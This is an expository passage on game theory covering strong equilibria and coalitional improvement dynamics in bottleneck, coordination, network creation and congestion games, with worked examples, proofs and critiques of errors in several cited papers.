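An outcome with the smallest sorted list of costs is a strong equilibrium, and no other outcome has a lower highest cost, but its total cost may be high. For example, four players must use road *g*, which costs nothing with up to four users and 9 each with five. A fifth player can choose between *g* and a private road that costs 10. He gains by moving to *g*, so the only strong equilibrium has all five players on *g*. His move lowers the highest cost from 10 to 9 but raises the total from 10 to 45. Harks and colleagues prove that the best strong equilibrium in games of this type never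 costs more in total than *n* times the lowest possible total, and that this bound is tight.

Lists other than the players' costs also work. In one of their examples, a two-player routing game, minimising the list of players' costs gives a strong equilibrium with costs 0 and 1. Minimising the list of road costs gives another, in which both players have cost 1.

Powers also help compute strong equilibria. Werth, Sperber and Krumke, in *Efficient Computation of Equilibria in Bottleneck Games via Game Transformation*, rank the possible resource costs from lowest to highest and replace the cost of rank *r* by $M^r$, where *M* is larger than the number of players times the largest number of resources a player can use. One use at a higher cost then outweighs all possible uses at lower costs, so an outcome that minimizes the total of the new costs is a strong equilibrium of the bottleneck game.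 When all players have equal weight and travel between the same two points of a network, a standard minimum-cost flow algorithm computes such an outcome in polynomial time.

### How much a group move can lower an exact potential

In coordination games on undirected graphs, the number of same-coloured edges is an exact potential, but it does not always rise along a coalitional improvement path. In the earlier game, it falls from 8 to 6 when the four central players switch to *x* together. Apt and colleagues bounded how far it can fall in such a move, and for several kinds of graph their bound shows that it cannot fall at all.

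Suppose a coalition *K* makes a profitable deviation. Call an edge internal if both its ends are in *K*, and a border edge if only one is. The members' total payoff counts each same-coloured internal edge twice and each same-coloured border edge once. No other edge can change status, so

$$\text{change in same-coloured edges} = \text{members' total gain} - \text{change in same-coloured internal edges}.$$

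For the four central players, the total gain is 4 and the number of same-coloured internal edges rises by 6, so the change is 4 − 6 = −2.

Now let *F* be a feedback edge set of the coalition, meaning a set of internal edges whose removal leaves no cycle among the members. Write $F_{\text{before}}$ and $F_{\text{after}}$ for the number of edges in *F* that are same-coloured before and after the deviation. The key lemma of Apt and colleagues is equivalent to

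$$\text{change in same-coloured edges} \;\ge\; 1 + F_{\text{before}} - F_{\text{after}}.$$

The proof uses the fact that payoffs are whole numbers. Each member therefore gains at least 1, and the total gain is at least |*K*|, the number of members. The internal edges outside *F* contain no cycle, so there are at most |*K*| − 1 of them, and they can add at most that many same-coloured edges. Subtracting this bound from the total gain leaves at least 1. Any other change in the number of same-coloured internal edges comes from *F*.

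A group move can therefore lower the count by at most |*F*| − 1. The four central players have six edges among them, and a connected graph on four nodes without cycles has three, so *F* needs three edges. The largest possible loss is then 2, which is the loss that occurs. With ten central players who have eight outer neighbours each, a smallest *F* has 36 edges, and the count falls from 80 to 45, a loss of 35 that again equals the bound.

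The lemma has a consequence that is easier to apply. If a profitable group move does not raise the count, then some cycle inside the coalition had no same-coloured edge before the move and is all one colour after it. Otherwise, every cycle inside the coalition would have an edge that was same-coloured before the move or is not same-coloured after it. Let *F* contain one such edge from each cycle. Every edge in *F* that is same-coloured after the move was also same-coloured before it, so by the lemma the count rises by at least 1.

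### Graphs on which the count works

In a colour forest, no cycle can be all one colour, so every profitable group move raises the number of edges whose endpoints share a colour. Coordination games on colour forests therefore have the c-FIP, and no improvement path has more steps than the graph has edges. Apt and colleagues combine this bound with their polynomial-time search for profitable coalitions to compute a strong equilibrium efficiently.

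If the whole game has only two colours, every member of a deviating coalition switches to the other colour, so the move doesn't change whether any two members match. The number of same-coloured edges inside the coalition therefore stays the same, and the total number in the graph rises by exactly the members' total gain. The game again has the c-FIP, whatever the graph.

A pseudoforest is a graph in which every connected component has at most one cycle. In such a graph, the number of same-coloured edges can stay the same when a coalition improves its payoffs. Suppose three players form a triangle, and each has one outer neighbour who can choose only a private colour. When each of the three chooses their outer neighbour's colour, they earn 1 each and the graph has three same-coloured edges. If all three switch to *x*, they earn 2 each, but the graph still has three same-coloured edges.

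Apt and colleagues solve this by also counting the cycles that are all one colour, and they use this second number to break ties in the first. Because players in different components do not affect each other, we can treat a group move as a separate move in each component. The group's members in any one component have at most one cycle among them, so *F* needs at most one edge, and by the lemma the first count cannot fall. If its total stays the same, it stays the same in every component where somebody moved, so each of those components has a cycle that has just become all one colour. The pair of numbers therefore rises at every profitable deviation, and the game has the c-FIP.

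In colour forests and in games with two colours, every outcome with the highest possible count is a strong equilibrium. In a pseudoforest, the tie-break matters. Both outcomes of the triangle game described above reach the highest count, but only the one where the three players choose *x* is a strong equilibrium.

The argument for forests depends on every match adding the same amount to a player's payoff. Suppose the edges of the triangle have weight 2, so that a match adds 2 to the payoff of each endpoint, and the edges to the outer neighbours have weight 1. Players 1 and 2 share only colour *a*, players 2 and 3 only *b*, and players 3 and 1 only *c*. The outer neighbours of players 1, 2 and 3 are fixed on *c*, *a* and *b* respectively. This graph is both a colour forest and a pseudoforest.

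Players 1 and 2 start on *a* and player 3 on *b*, with payoffs 2, 3 and 1. Players 1 and 3 both gain by moving to *c*, where they get 3 and 2. Then players 3 and 2 gain by moving to *b*, and players 2 and 1 by moving back to *a*. The total weight of same-coloured edges is 4 throughout, and the players can repeat this loop forever. The game has no strong equilibrium, because in every outcome some player or pair can gain by deviating. The proof for two colours still works with such weights, because it does not compare gains with numbers of edges.

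### Two other orders for coordination games

On a complete graph, where all players are neighbours, a coalition's improving move can reduce the number of same-coloured edges, but ordering outcomes by their payoffs, listed from largest to smallest, works. Suppose twelve players form four groups of three, each group with its own colour. Everyone earns 2, and there are 12 same-coloured edges. If one player from each group switches to a new colour *x*, the four movers earn 3 each, the eight others drop to 1, and only 10 same-coloured edges remain. The outcome still ranks higher in the payoff order, because its list starts with 3 instead of 2.

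Apt and colleagues prove this for all uniform games, in which neighbours who choose the same colour always have equal payoffs. If no outsider loses from a group move, the sorted list rises. If some outsiders lose, let *v* be the highest payoff any of them had before the move. An outsider who dropped from *v* must have lost a neighbour of the same colour, who changed colour as part of the coalition. Because the game is uniform, that neighbour also had *v* and now has more. Everyone who had more than *v* still has at least as much, so the number of players above *v* has grown and the sorted list has risen.

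Uniform games include every coordination game on a complete graph. They also include games in which, for each colour, the players who can choose it form one or more separate groups of mutual neighbours.

For directed graphs without cycles, the payoffs should be listed in a fixed order of the players instead of being sorted. Apt and colleagues number the players so that every edge leads from a lower number to a higher one. A player's payoff then depends only on the choices of that player and lower-numbered players. When a coalition deviates profitably, its lowest-numbered member gains and no lower-numbered player is affected. The list therefore rises at every profitable deviation if we compare payoffs in order of the players' numbers. This argument allows for weights and for bonuses on particular colours. It also applies beyond coordination games, to any finite game whose players can be numbered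 so that nobody's payoff depends on higher-numbered players.

### How a proof attempt fails

A candidate function fails if even one profitable deviation moves it in the wrong direction. Harks and colleagues give an example of a bottleneck game where the list of resource costs fails. Two players choose between resource *f*, which always costs 10, and resource *g*, whose cost equals its number of users. If both are on *f*, the list is (10, 0). When one moves to *g*, her cost drops from 10 to 1, but the list rises to (10, 1). The game still has the c-FIP, because the list of players' costs falls from (10, 10) to (10, 1). If every resource's cost strictly rises with each additional user, the list of resource costs also works.

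A cycle of profitable deviations is more serious, because it rules out every candidate, as in the two-road game. Apt and colleagues give an example on a directed ring. Take three players, each of whom earns 1 by matching the player before them, with player 3 coming before player 1. From (*a*, *b*, *b*), player 2 gains by switching to *a*, and player 1 then gains by switching to *b*. This gives (*b*, *a*, *b*), which is the starting outcome moved one place round the ring. Four more moves of the same kind lead back to (*a*, *b*, *b*). When such a cycle exists, the only options are to restrict the moves or settle for a weaker property.

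Sometimes the reasoning is at fault rather than the candidate. Luckraz (2026), in *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games*, assigns several functions to each outcome and considers only deviations by single players. One of his conditions requires that, for each profitable deviation, some weighted sum of the functions rises, where all weights are non-negative and the weight on the mover's own function is positive. The weights may differ from one deviation to the next. His Theorem 7.8 is that every finite game meeting this condition has a pure Nash equilibrium.

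However, every finite game meets the condition, because we can use the players' payoffs as the functions and put all the weight on whoever moves. The theorem would then imply that matching pennies has a pure equilibrium, which it does not. The proof adds up the weights for all the deviations and uses the total as one common weighting, but weights that suit one deviation may be wrong for another. In matching pennies, each player has two profitable deviations, so each payoff gets a total weight of 2. The weighted sum is then 0 at every outcome, so it never rises.

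Luckraz also gives a sound version, which requires one weighting that works for all profitable deviations. To prove the c-FIP, the same weighting would also have to work for every deviation by a coalition. The LIP avoids shifting weights because it compares all outcomes by one fixed order, whoever moves.

Testing a proposed theorem on a game known to have no equilibrium often exposes errors like this. Matching pennies is a good test for claims about single players, but the two-road game is better for claims about coalitions because it has an exact potential and no strong equilibrium.

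### Infinite strategy sets

When players choose from infinitely many strategies, a function that falls at every profitable deviation no longer guarantees that paths end. Suppose a single player picks a number *x* from 0 to 1 and has cost 1 − *x*. The player can move from ½ to ¾, then to ⅞, and so on forever, although *x* = 1 is an equilibrium. If we change the cost at *x* = 1 from 0 to 1, the game has no equilibrium, because some number below 1 always gives a lower cost. The game still has the LIP, since the player's own cost falls at every profitable deviation.

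Converting lists to single numbers can also fail, because one power *M* must work for every deviation, and infinitely many deviations may have no smallest gain. Harks and colleagues compare this with a theorem that Gérard Debreu published in 1954. It concerns pairs of numbers from 0 to 1, ordered by the first number, with the second breaking ties. No function can represent this order by single numbers. If one did, its values at (*x*, 0) and (*x*, 1) would be the ends of an interval for each *x*, and these intervals could not overlap. Each interval would then contain a different fraction, but there are more values of *x* than there are fractions.

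Harks and colleagues prove that a game has a strong equilibrium if its strategy sets are closed and bounded and it has the LIP with a list whose entries vary continuously with the players' choices. The largest entry of such a list is a continuous function, so it has a minimum. Among the outcomes that attain this minimum, the second-largest entry also has a minimum, and so on down the list. An outcome left at the end has the smallest possible list, so no coalition can profitably deviate from it. Improvement paths may still go on forever, as in the example of the player who pays 1 − *x*.

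The players' costs can be discontinuous even when the resource costs are continuous. In a splittable bottleneck game, players can divide their traffic among several routes. Suppose one player has one unit to send and can use two roads, one whose cost equals its traffic and one that always costs 2. Sending everything by the first road costs 1, but sending even a tiny amount by the second raises the player's cost to 2.

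Harks and colleagues therefore replace the players' costs with a pair of numbers for each resource, its cost and its total traffic. They compare costs first and use traffic to break ties, because a resource's cost may stay the same when a player leaves it. In the game with resources *f* and *g*, for instance, the largest pair falls from (10, 2) to (10, 1) when one player leaves *f*, even though *f* still costs 10. The pairs for all resources are continuous, and the sorted list of them falls at every profitable deviation, so every splittable bottleneck game with continuous resource costs has a strong equilibrium.

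In *On the Existence of Strong Nash Equilibria*, Nessah and Tian give conditions for existence that do not involve improvement paths.

A slightly weaker guarantee holds if the resource costs in a splittable bottleneck game are bounded but may jump. For any positive number α, there is an outcome from which no coalition can lower every member's cost by more than α. To prove this, Harks and colleagues again use sums of *M*-th powers. They show that, for a large enough *M*, a coalition's move that saves every member more than α lowers the sum by at least $(\alpha/2)^M$. The sum cannot fall below zero, so every path made up of such moves ends after finitely many steps.

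## Proving that some coalitional path ends when others cycle

A game in which group moves can loop may still be c-weakly acyclic. To prove that it is, we have to show how to reach a strong equilibrium from any starting point, specifying who moves at each step and what they switch to.

### An outcome that everyone prefers

The easiest case is one where a single coalitional move ends the path. Suppose an outcome s gives each player more than any outcome where that player chooses a different strategy. From any other outcome, the players whose strategies differ from those in s can switch to them together and all gain. No coalition can then gain by leaving s.

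Apt and colleagues use this idea to construct a c-weakly acyclic game without the c-FIP. They take an undirected coordination game with eight players and no strong equilibrium, and add a common colour *d* to every player's list. Players who stick to the old colours can keep making profitable moves forever, but they can also all switch to *d* at any time.

The idea also works in their game with ten players and no strong equilibrium, although some players in it have no reason to join the first move. The game has six inner players, each with four inner neighbours. Four of the six also have one outer neighbour, who can choose only a single colour. With the old colours, an inner player can match at most two inner neighbours and one outer neighbour, and so earns at most 3.

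Now suppose *d* is added to every list. All the inner players who are not on *d* can switch to it together and earn at least 4. An outer player may not gain by joining them, because she may already earn 1, her maximum. But once her only neighbour is on *d*, she earns 0 on her old colour and gains by switching to *d*. Two group moves are therefore enough to put every player on *d* from any starting point.

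### From a Nash equilibrium to a strong one

Another approach is to reach a Nash equilibrium through moves by single players and then deal with any coalition that can still gain. If a game is weakly acyclic and all its Nash equilibria are strong, no such coalition remains, so the game is c-weakly acyclic. This covers every game that has the FIP and only strong Nash equilibria. Such a game can still lack the c-FIP, since coalitions may cycle among outcomes that are not Nash equilibria.

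On a directed ring, the path needs a group move at the end. Each of the *n* players earns 1 by matching the player before them, and we saw earlier that single moves can cycle forever. Apt and colleagues avoid such cycles by letting players 1 to *n* − 1 move in order, each to a best reply. A move affects only the next player on the ring, so after this round only player *n* can still want to move. If player *n* moves, they copy the colour *c* of player *n* − 1. Player 1 may then want to copy *c*, then player 2, and so on. The copying stops at the latest at player *n* − 1, who already has *c*.

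A path of this kind has at most 2*n* − 1 steps, even if the edges have different weights and one player receives bonuses for certain colours. Apt and colleagues also find short paths when two players have bonuses, or when everyone may have bonuses but at most two edges have a weight other than 1.

With three bonuses and three such weights, there may be no Nash equilibrium at all. Simon and Wojtczak (2016), in *Efficient Local Search in Coordination Games on Graphs*, give an example with three players, in which a match pays 2:

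| Player | Gains by matching | Colours | Bonus of 1 for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | player 3 | *a*, *b* | *a* |
| 2 | player 1 | *a*, *c* | *c* |
| 3 | player 2 | *b*, *c* | *b* |

Six of the eight outcomes form a loop, with the mover written above each arrow:

$$(a,a,b)\xrightarrow{1}(b,a,b)\xrightarrow{2}(b,c,b)\xrightarrow{3}(b,c,c)\xrightarrow{1}(a,c,c)\xrightarrow{2}(a,a,c)\xrightarrow{3}(a,a,b)$$

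At the other two outcomes, (*a*, *c*, *b*) and (*b*, *a*, *c*), no two players match, and any single player can gain by moving.

When single moves reach a Nash equilibrium *s* on a ring, one group move is enough to end the path. As shown earlier, the only coalition that can profitably leave *s* is the whole ring, and everyone must switch to the same colour. If several colours would benefit everyone, Apt and colleagues pick any player, say player 1, and choose the one of those colours that gives her the highest payoff. The new outcome is called *s′*.

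No single player gains by leaving *s′*. A player who switched to another colour would match nobody and receive only the bonus for that colour. Switching to that colour at *s* would have given the player at least the same bonus. Since *s* is a Nash equilibrium, the bonus is no more than the player's payoff at *s*, which is less than the payoff at *s′*. If *s′* were not a strong equilibrium, the whole ring could therefore gain by moving to another colour. But that colour would also be better for everyone than *s*, and it would give player 1 more than the chosen colour did, which contradicts how that colour was chosen.

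### Joining rings together

These paths can be combined when a graph consists of several rings. In their 2016 paper, Apt and colleagues consider directed graphs in which every strongly connected component is a single player or a directed ring. They number the components so that every edge between two components leads from a lower number to a higher one, and settle them in that order. When they settle a component, the choices in earlier components are fixed and act like bonuses. The final outcome is a strong equilibrium. If a coalition could gain, its members in the lowest-numbered component involved would gain without the others, which is impossible because that component is already at a strong equilibrium.

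An open chain consists of *m* rings of *v* players, and each ring shares one player with the next, so this order is not available. A shared player gains from matching a neighbour in each of the two rings. Within one ring, the shared player's neighbour in the other ring acts as a bonus of 1 for choosing that neighbour's current colour. Each ring therefore has at most two players with bonuses, and can settle in at most 3*v* single moves.

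Apt and colleagues always settle the lowest-numbered ring in which someone can gain. This can unsettle the ring before it, so the procedure sometimes has to go back. However, once ring *j* and all earlier rings have settled, no later move can disturb them if the player whom ring *j* shares with ring *j* + 1 matches her neighbour in ring *j*. This match earns her at least 1. If she earns exactly 1, her two neighbours have different colours, so she cannot do better alone. If she earns 2, she already has the maximum.

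Apt and colleagues use this to construct a weak potential, a list of four numbers that rises each time a ring settles and takes at most *m*³ different values. Moves by single players can therefore reach a Nash equilibrium within 3*vm*³ steps.

If a coalition can still gain there, it includes a whole ring that switches to one colour. Nobody in that ring moves again. Players who belong to no other ring already earn their maximum of 1. A player shared with another ring could gain only by matching both her neighbours, but one of them is in the first ring and keeps its colour. Each group move fixes another ring, which shares no player with those fixed before. There are therefore at most *m*/2 group moves, rounded up. With the single moves in between, the path has at most 4*vm*⁴ steps.

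For a chain of ten rings of five players, this bound is 200,000 steps. The chain has 41 players, and if each has two colours, the game has about 2.2 trillion outcomes.

Simon and Wojtczak find that closed chains, in which the last ring also shares a player with the first, are c-weakly acyclic too. But if edges can have different weights, a closed chain of three rings may have no Nash equilibrium.

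### Two colours, one at a time

Every coordination game on a directed graph that uses only two colours is c-weakly acyclic. (On undirected graphs such games even have the c-FIP.) Apt and colleagues construct an improvement path in two phases. In phase 1, coalitions make profitable moves in which every mover switches to blue, and in phase 2 they make profitable moves in which every mover switches to red. Each phase ends when no such move is left. The number of blue players rises at each step of phase 1 and falls at each step of phase 2, so the path has at most 2*n* steps.

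The proof that the path ends at a strong equilibrium uses only positive population monotonicity, the property that a player's payoff never falls when more players choose the same strategy. Let *s*¹ be the outcome after phase 1 and *s*² the outcome after phase 2, and suppose a coalition could profitably deviate from *s*².

Let *L* be the members of the coalition who would switch to blue. *L* is not empty, since otherwise phase 2 would have continued. By monotonicity, the members of *L* would still gain if the rest of the coalition stayed blue instead of moving to red.

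No member of *L* was already red at *s*¹. Suppose some were, and call them *M*. Phase 2 only turned blue players red, so *s*¹ had at least as many blue players as *s*² and at most as many red ones. By monotonicity, switching to blue at *s*¹ would have been at least as attractive to *M* as it is when *L* moves from *s*², and staying red would have been at most as attractive as at *s*². The members of *M* could therefore have gained by switching to blue at *s*¹, but phase 1 ended because no such move was left.

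So every member of *L* was blue at *s*¹ and turned red during phase 2. Let *i* be one of the first to do so. Just before that move, all of *L* was blue, along with everyone who is blue at *s*². By monotonicity, *i* then earned at least as much as she would if *L* returned to blue from *s*², which is more than she earns at *s*². But she gained by moving to red, and later moves to red could only raise her payoff, so she earns more at *s*² than she did before that move. This contradiction shows that *s*² is a strong equilibrium.

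The phases prevent loops like the earlier one on a directed ring of three players, in which moves to *a* and moves to *b* alternate. If only moves to *a* are allowed at first, play from (*a*, *b*, *b*) ends after player 2 and then player 3 switch to *a*, because all three players then match.

The argument fails with three colours, even if each player can choose only two of them, as in the game without a Nash equilibrium above.

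### Rules for who moves next

Each of these proofs depends on a rule for the order of moves, like the schedulers that Apt and Simon study for single-player moves. A game respects a scheduler if every path that follows it ends. Respecting a scheduler is a stronger property than weak acyclicity, because the scheduler determines only who moves, not which profitable move that player makes.

Apt and Simon prove that if any scheduler guarantees that play ends, even one that uses the whole history of play, then so does one that uses only the current outcome. They start with the set of Nash equilibria and repeatedly add any outcome at which some player can gain and all of that player's profitable moves lead into the set. If the set eventually contains every outcome, the scheduler can choose, at each added outcome, the player who allowed it to be added, and play must end. If some outcomes are left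 out, any player the scheduler chooses at one of them has a profitable move to another, so play can continue forever and no scheduler can guarantee that it ends. The same argument applies to coalitions, starting from the strong equilibria and using a rule that chooses which coalition moves.

The simplest schedulers use a fixed priority list and choose the first player on it who can gain. Apt and Simon show that any such list makes the moves end in a ring game where a player gets 1 for matching the player before, 0 for opting out and −1 otherwise. With three or more players and a shared strategy besides opting out, moves by single players can cycle, but with a priority list they always end with everyone choosing the same strategy. If everyone has opted out, they can all move together to a shared strategy and earn 1 each, the maximum.

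The two-colour proof works like a scheduler for coalitions. It restricts which colour players may switch to, but any coalition that can gain may move. The proofs for rings with bonuses are more restrictive because they also specify which best reply a player chooses.

### From short paths to algorithms

We can compute a strong equilibrium by starting from any outcome and following a rule that always leads to one in few steps. The running time is the number of steps multiplied by the time needed to find each move. Proving only that a finite path exists does not guarantee a fast computation, since, as Apt and colleagues point out, improvement paths in some games are exponentially long. Random moves also reach a Nash equilibrium in weakly acyclic games, but Simon and Wojtczak note that this may take more than a polynomial number of steps.

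The table gives the results for directed coordination games with *n* players, *e* edges and *l* colours. Running times leave out constant factors.

| Game | Steps to a strong equilibrium | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Ring with weights, at most one player with bonuses | 2*n* | *nl* |
| Ring with bonuses, at most one weight other than 1 | 3*n* | *nl* |
| Ring with weights, two players with bonuses | 3*n* + 1 | *nl* |
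| Ring with bonuses, two weights other than 1 | 4*n* | *nl* |
| Open chain of *m* rings of *v* players | 4*vm*⁴ | *vm*⁴*l* |
| No directed cycles, weights and bonuses allowed | *n* | *nl* + *e* |
| Two colours, any graph | 2*n* | *n*² + *ne* |

Apt and colleagues' summary table differs from their proofs in two places. It gives 3*n* steps for rings with two bonuses, where the proof gives 3*n* + 1, and a running time of *v*²*m*⁵*l* for open chains, where the proof gives the lower *vm*⁴*l*. For graphs without directed cycles they state a bound of *n* − 1 steps, but this holds only without bonuses. With two players, for example, both may have to move if player 1 has a bonus for a new colour and player 2 wants to match player 1.

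In the two-colour case, Algorithm 2, which finds the largest coalition able to switch to a given colour, takes about *n* + *e* operations per step, where *n* is the number of players and *e* the number of edges. For a game with 1,000 players and 10,000 edges, the total is some multiple of 11 million operations, although the game has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ outcomes.

### Network creation games

Janus and de Keijzer (2018), in *On Strong Equilibria and Improvement Dynamics in Network Creation Games*, study a game in which all three kinds of result occur, depending on one price. Each of *n* ≥ 3 players buys links to any others at a price of α per link, and everybody can use every link. The distance between two players is the number of links on the shortest route between them, or infinity if there is none. Player *i*'s cost is

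$$c_i(s) = \alpha \cdot (\text{links bought by } i) + \sum_{j \ne i} \text{distance}(i,j).$$

When a link costs less than 1, a player always gains by buying a link to anyone at distance 2 or more, because it shortens that distance by at least 1. Her best reply is therefore to link to everyone not yet linked to her and to cancel any link that the other player also buys. Each such reply increases the number of links with exactly one buyer, so moves by single players can always reach a complete network in which no link is bought twice. At these link costs every Nash equilibrium is strong, so the game is c-weakly acyclic.

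It does not have the c-FIP. Suppose α is 0.5, player 1 buys a link to player 2, and player 3 buys one to player 1. Players 1, 2 and 3 then have costs of 2.5, 3 and 3.5. Player 2 now buys a link to player 3, who cancels her own link to player 1. Player 2's cost falls from 3 to 2.5 and player 3's from 3.5 to 3, while player 1's rises to 3.5. The network has the same shape as before, but with player 2 in the middle instead of player 1, so after three such moves the players are back where they started. Janus and de Keijzer extend this cycle to any number of players.

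When links cost exactly 1, the game is still c-weakly acyclic, but moves by single players may not be enough to reach a strong equilibrium. They lead to a Nash equilibrium, where any two players are at most two links apart. If the missing links (pairs of players with no direct link) contain a cycle, the players on it can act together, each buying the link to the next player. Each then pays 1 and comes one step closer to two others. Once the missing links contain no cycle, the outcome is a strong equilibrium.

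In a star with one centre and four outer players, the outer players can each buy a link to the next in a circle. Only two links are then missing, and they form no cycle, so one group move is enough.

To show that the c-FIP can fail at this price, Janus and de Keijzer use a game with 13 players, seven of whom have costs of 36, 27, 26, 25, 24, 23 and 21. The first six rearrange their links so that each takes the next player's position. All six gain, while the seventh drops to the worst position. After seven such moves, everyone is back in their original position.

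When a link costs α, with α strictly between 1 and 2, the three-player game has the c-FIP. The four-player game is c-weakly acyclic but lacks the c-FIP, because coalitional improvements can loop. In a star with three outer players, the outer players together each buy a link to the next, and each pays α and saves 2 in distance. Each new link shortens its buyer's distances by only 1, because the other player is also reachable through the centre. The three therefore cancel their links one at a time, each saving α − 1, which restores the star. The same loop works for three outer players in any larger star. It does not work when α is exactly 1 or 2, because one of the two kinds of move then brings no gain.

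With five or more players there is no strong equilibrium, so no coalitional path ends. If a strong equilibrium existed, its missing links could not contain a cycle, because the players on the cycle would each pay less than 2 to save 2.

No three players could all be linked to one another, either. In such a triangle, we can name the players *i*, *j* and *k* so that *i* pays for the link to *j*, and *j* for the link to *k*. Player *i* keeps her link to *j* only because cancelling it would add at least 2 to her distances. She could still reach *j* through *k*, which adds only 1 to the distance to *j*, so there must be another player *u*, linked to *j*, whom *i* can reach in two steps only through *j*. Similarly, there is a player *w*, linked to *k*, whom *j* can reach in two steps only through *k*. Players *i* and *u* are not linked, because they are two steps apart, and *w* is linked to neither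 of them, because otherwise *j* could reach *w* in two steps without *k*. The three missing links among *i*, *u* and *w* form a cycle, which we have already ruled out.

So the missing links form a graph without cycles, and we can split the players into two groups so that every missing link joins players from different groups. With five players, one group has at least three members. The members of that group are all linked to one another, so they include a triangle, which we have also ruled out.

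When a link costs α ≥ 2, Janus and de Keijzer prove that every star in which nobody pays for a link twice is a strong equilibrium, as Andelman, Feldman and Mansour had conjectured. They also show how to reach one from any tree if α is less than *n*/2. Every tree has a central player whose removal leaves no piece with more than half of the players. Anyone not yet linked to the central player can buy a link to her and come closer to at least *n*/2 players, which is worth more than α. Once everyone has such a link, every other link is worth only 1 to its buyer, who cancels it.

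For example, suppose seven players stand in a line, with player 4 in the middle, and a link costs 3. Player 1 buys a link to player 4, which reduces the sum of her distances from 21 to 13, and player 7 gains as much by doing the same. Players 2 and 6 then buy links to player 4, and each reduces the sum of her distances by 4. The buyers of the links 1–2, 2–3, 5–6 and 6–7 now cancel them, since each cancellation saves 3 and adds only 1 to the buyer's distances. After these eight moves, each by a single player, the network is a star.

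| Price of a link | Players | c-FIP | c-weakly acyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | any | no | yes |
| 1 | any | fails in a game with 13 players | yes |
| Above 1 | 3 | yes | yes |
| Between 1 and 2 | 4 | no | yes |
| Between 1 and 2 | 5 or more | no | no, as there is no strong equilibrium |
| 2 or more | 4 or more | fails in known examples | proved only from trees, for α below *n*/2 |

Janus and de Keijzer claim more in their table than their theorems support. They list paths from trees as reaching a strong equilibrium for every α between 1 and *n*/2, but their proof covers only α of at least 2. For α between 1 and 2, the same moves still lead to a star, which is a Nash equilibrium. With five or more players it cannot be strong, so the claim is false there. The table also rules out the c-FIP for all α above 2, although they prove that three-player games have it for every α above 1. For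 large α, they show only that some games lack it.

They leave open whether the game is c-weakly acyclic when α is at least 2 and play starts from a network that is not a tree, or when α is at least *n*/2.

### Strong equilibria that play cannot reach

A proof can also fail because the game is not c-weakly acyclic, even though it has a strong equilibrium. The three-player game of Simon and Wojtczak becomes an example if we add a colour *d* with no bonus to every player's list. When all three choose *d*, each earns 2, the most anyone can earn, so (*d*, *d*, *d*) is a strong equilibrium.

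Play that has entered the six-step loop never gets there. At every outcome in the loop, one player matches the player before them and already earns 2, so that player will not move. If the other two switched to *d*, one of them would need to match the player who stayed, and would earn 0 for failing to. So no group in the loop can gain by moving to *d*, and group moves among the old colours only lead to other outcomes in the loop.

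Unlike the common colour in the earlier games, *d* gives players no more than the best-off player already gets. If choosing *d* brought each player a bonus of 1, each would get 3 at (*d*, *d*, *d*). All three could then move to it together from any outcome, and the game would be c-weakly acyclic.

Apt and colleagues show that this can happen even when there are no bonuses, every player has the same three colours, and a directed path leads from every player to every other. Their game has twelve players, and each of the three outcomes in which they all choose the same colour is a strong equilibrium. But from one starting point, only players 1, 2 and 3 ever move.

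The other nine players do not move. Three of them, *A*, *B* and *C*, already earn 5, the most they can get. Each of the remaining six gains equally from matching either of two neighbours, and already matches one of them, who is *A*, *B* or *C*. Such a player could gain only if that neighbour moved too, and that neighbour will not move. With these nine choices fixed, players 1, 2 and 3 play a game on a ring with the same pattern of best replies as the three-player game without a Nash equilibrium, so no coalitional path ends.

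The example uses weighted edges, but Apt and colleagues note that extra players can replace the weights without changing how the game behaves.

This suggests how to disprove c-weak acyclicity without drawing the whole improvement graph. If there is an outcome at which some players will never join a profitable move, whatever the others do, and the remaining players have no strong equilibrium in the reduced game among themselves, then no coalitional path from that outcome ends.

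## Using the existence theorems for congestion games

Every congestion game has the FIP, and so a Nash equilibrium, but the two-road game, which mixes rising and falling costs, has no strong equilibrium. If all costs move in the same direction, whether a strong equilibrium exists depends on the shape of the network and on where the players start and finish. These results apply when each player's cost is the sum of the costs along their route. Bottleneck games, by contrast, have the c-FIP on every network if costs never fall with use.

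### Three classes of networks

A network here consists of points and one-way arcs, with one point as the source and another as the sink. Every arc lies on some route from source to sink, but players may start and finish at other points. Two networks can be joined in series, so that the sink of one becomes the source of the other, or in parallel, so that they share a source and a sink.

- A network is series-parallel if these two joins can build it from single arcs.
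- It is multiextension-parallel if they can do so with a bundle of parallel arcs as one of the two parts in every series join.
- It is extension-parallel if they can do so with a single arc as one of the two parts in every series join.

A single arc counts as a bundle, so every extension-parallel network is multiextension-parallel, and every multiextension-parallel network is series-parallel.

| Network | Extension-parallel | Multiextension-parallel | Series-parallel |
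|---|---|---|---|
| One arc, then a choice of two arcs | yes | yes | yes |
| A choice of two arcs, then another choice of two arcs | no | yes | yes |
| Double detour: a choice between one arc and a path of two arcs, twice in a row | no | no | yes |
| Bridge: two paths of two arcs, with an extra arc from the middle of one to the middle of the other | no | no | no |

For larger networks, Holzman and Monderer prove that a network is series-parallel exactly when it contains no bridge, including one with longer paths in place of some arcs. It is multiextension-parallel exactly when it also contains no double detour, including one with a path between its halves.

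### The guide

Their main results fit in one table, which gives the networks on which a strong equilibrium is certain to exist.

| Players' origins and destinations | Costs rise with use | Costs fall with use |
|---|---|---|
| Same origin, same destination | extension-parallel | all networks |
| Same origin, any destinations | extension-parallel | series-parallel |
| Any origins, any destinations | extension-parallel | multiextension-parallel |

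Constant costs count as both rising and falling. Players with different origins and a common destination belong in the second row, because reversing all the arcs gives them a common origin and different destinations.

Each condition is both sufficient and necessary. Every game with such costs and locations on a network in the class has a strong equilibrium, however many players there are, while on any other network some choice of costs and locations gives a game without one. For falling costs, Holzman and Monderer prove necessity by finding a bridge or double detour inside the network, placing a game without a strong equilibrium on it, and making the costs of the other arcs so high that nobody uses them. A particular game on a network outside the class may still have a strong equilibrium.

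### When costs fall with use

The easiest case is the one in which all *n* players share an origin and a destination. They then have the same list of routes. Let $c_a(k)$ be the cost of arc $a$ to each of its $k$ users, and let $R^*$ be the route that would cost least if everybody used it, so that it minimises $\sum_{a \in R} c_a(n)$. Now take any outcome and any player in it, and let $R$ be that player's route and $k_a$ the number of users of arc $a$. The player pays

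$$\sum_{a \in R} c_a(k_a) \;\ge\; \sum_{a \in R} c_a(n) \;\ge\; \sum_{a \in R^*} c_a(n).$$

The first inequality holds because no arc has more than *n* users and costs fall with use, and the second because of how we chose $R^*$. The last sum is each player's cost when all players use $R^*$. No player has a lower cost in any other outcome, so no coalition can gain by deviating. The proof does not use the network, so it covers any congestion game with falling costs in which all players have the same allowed sets.

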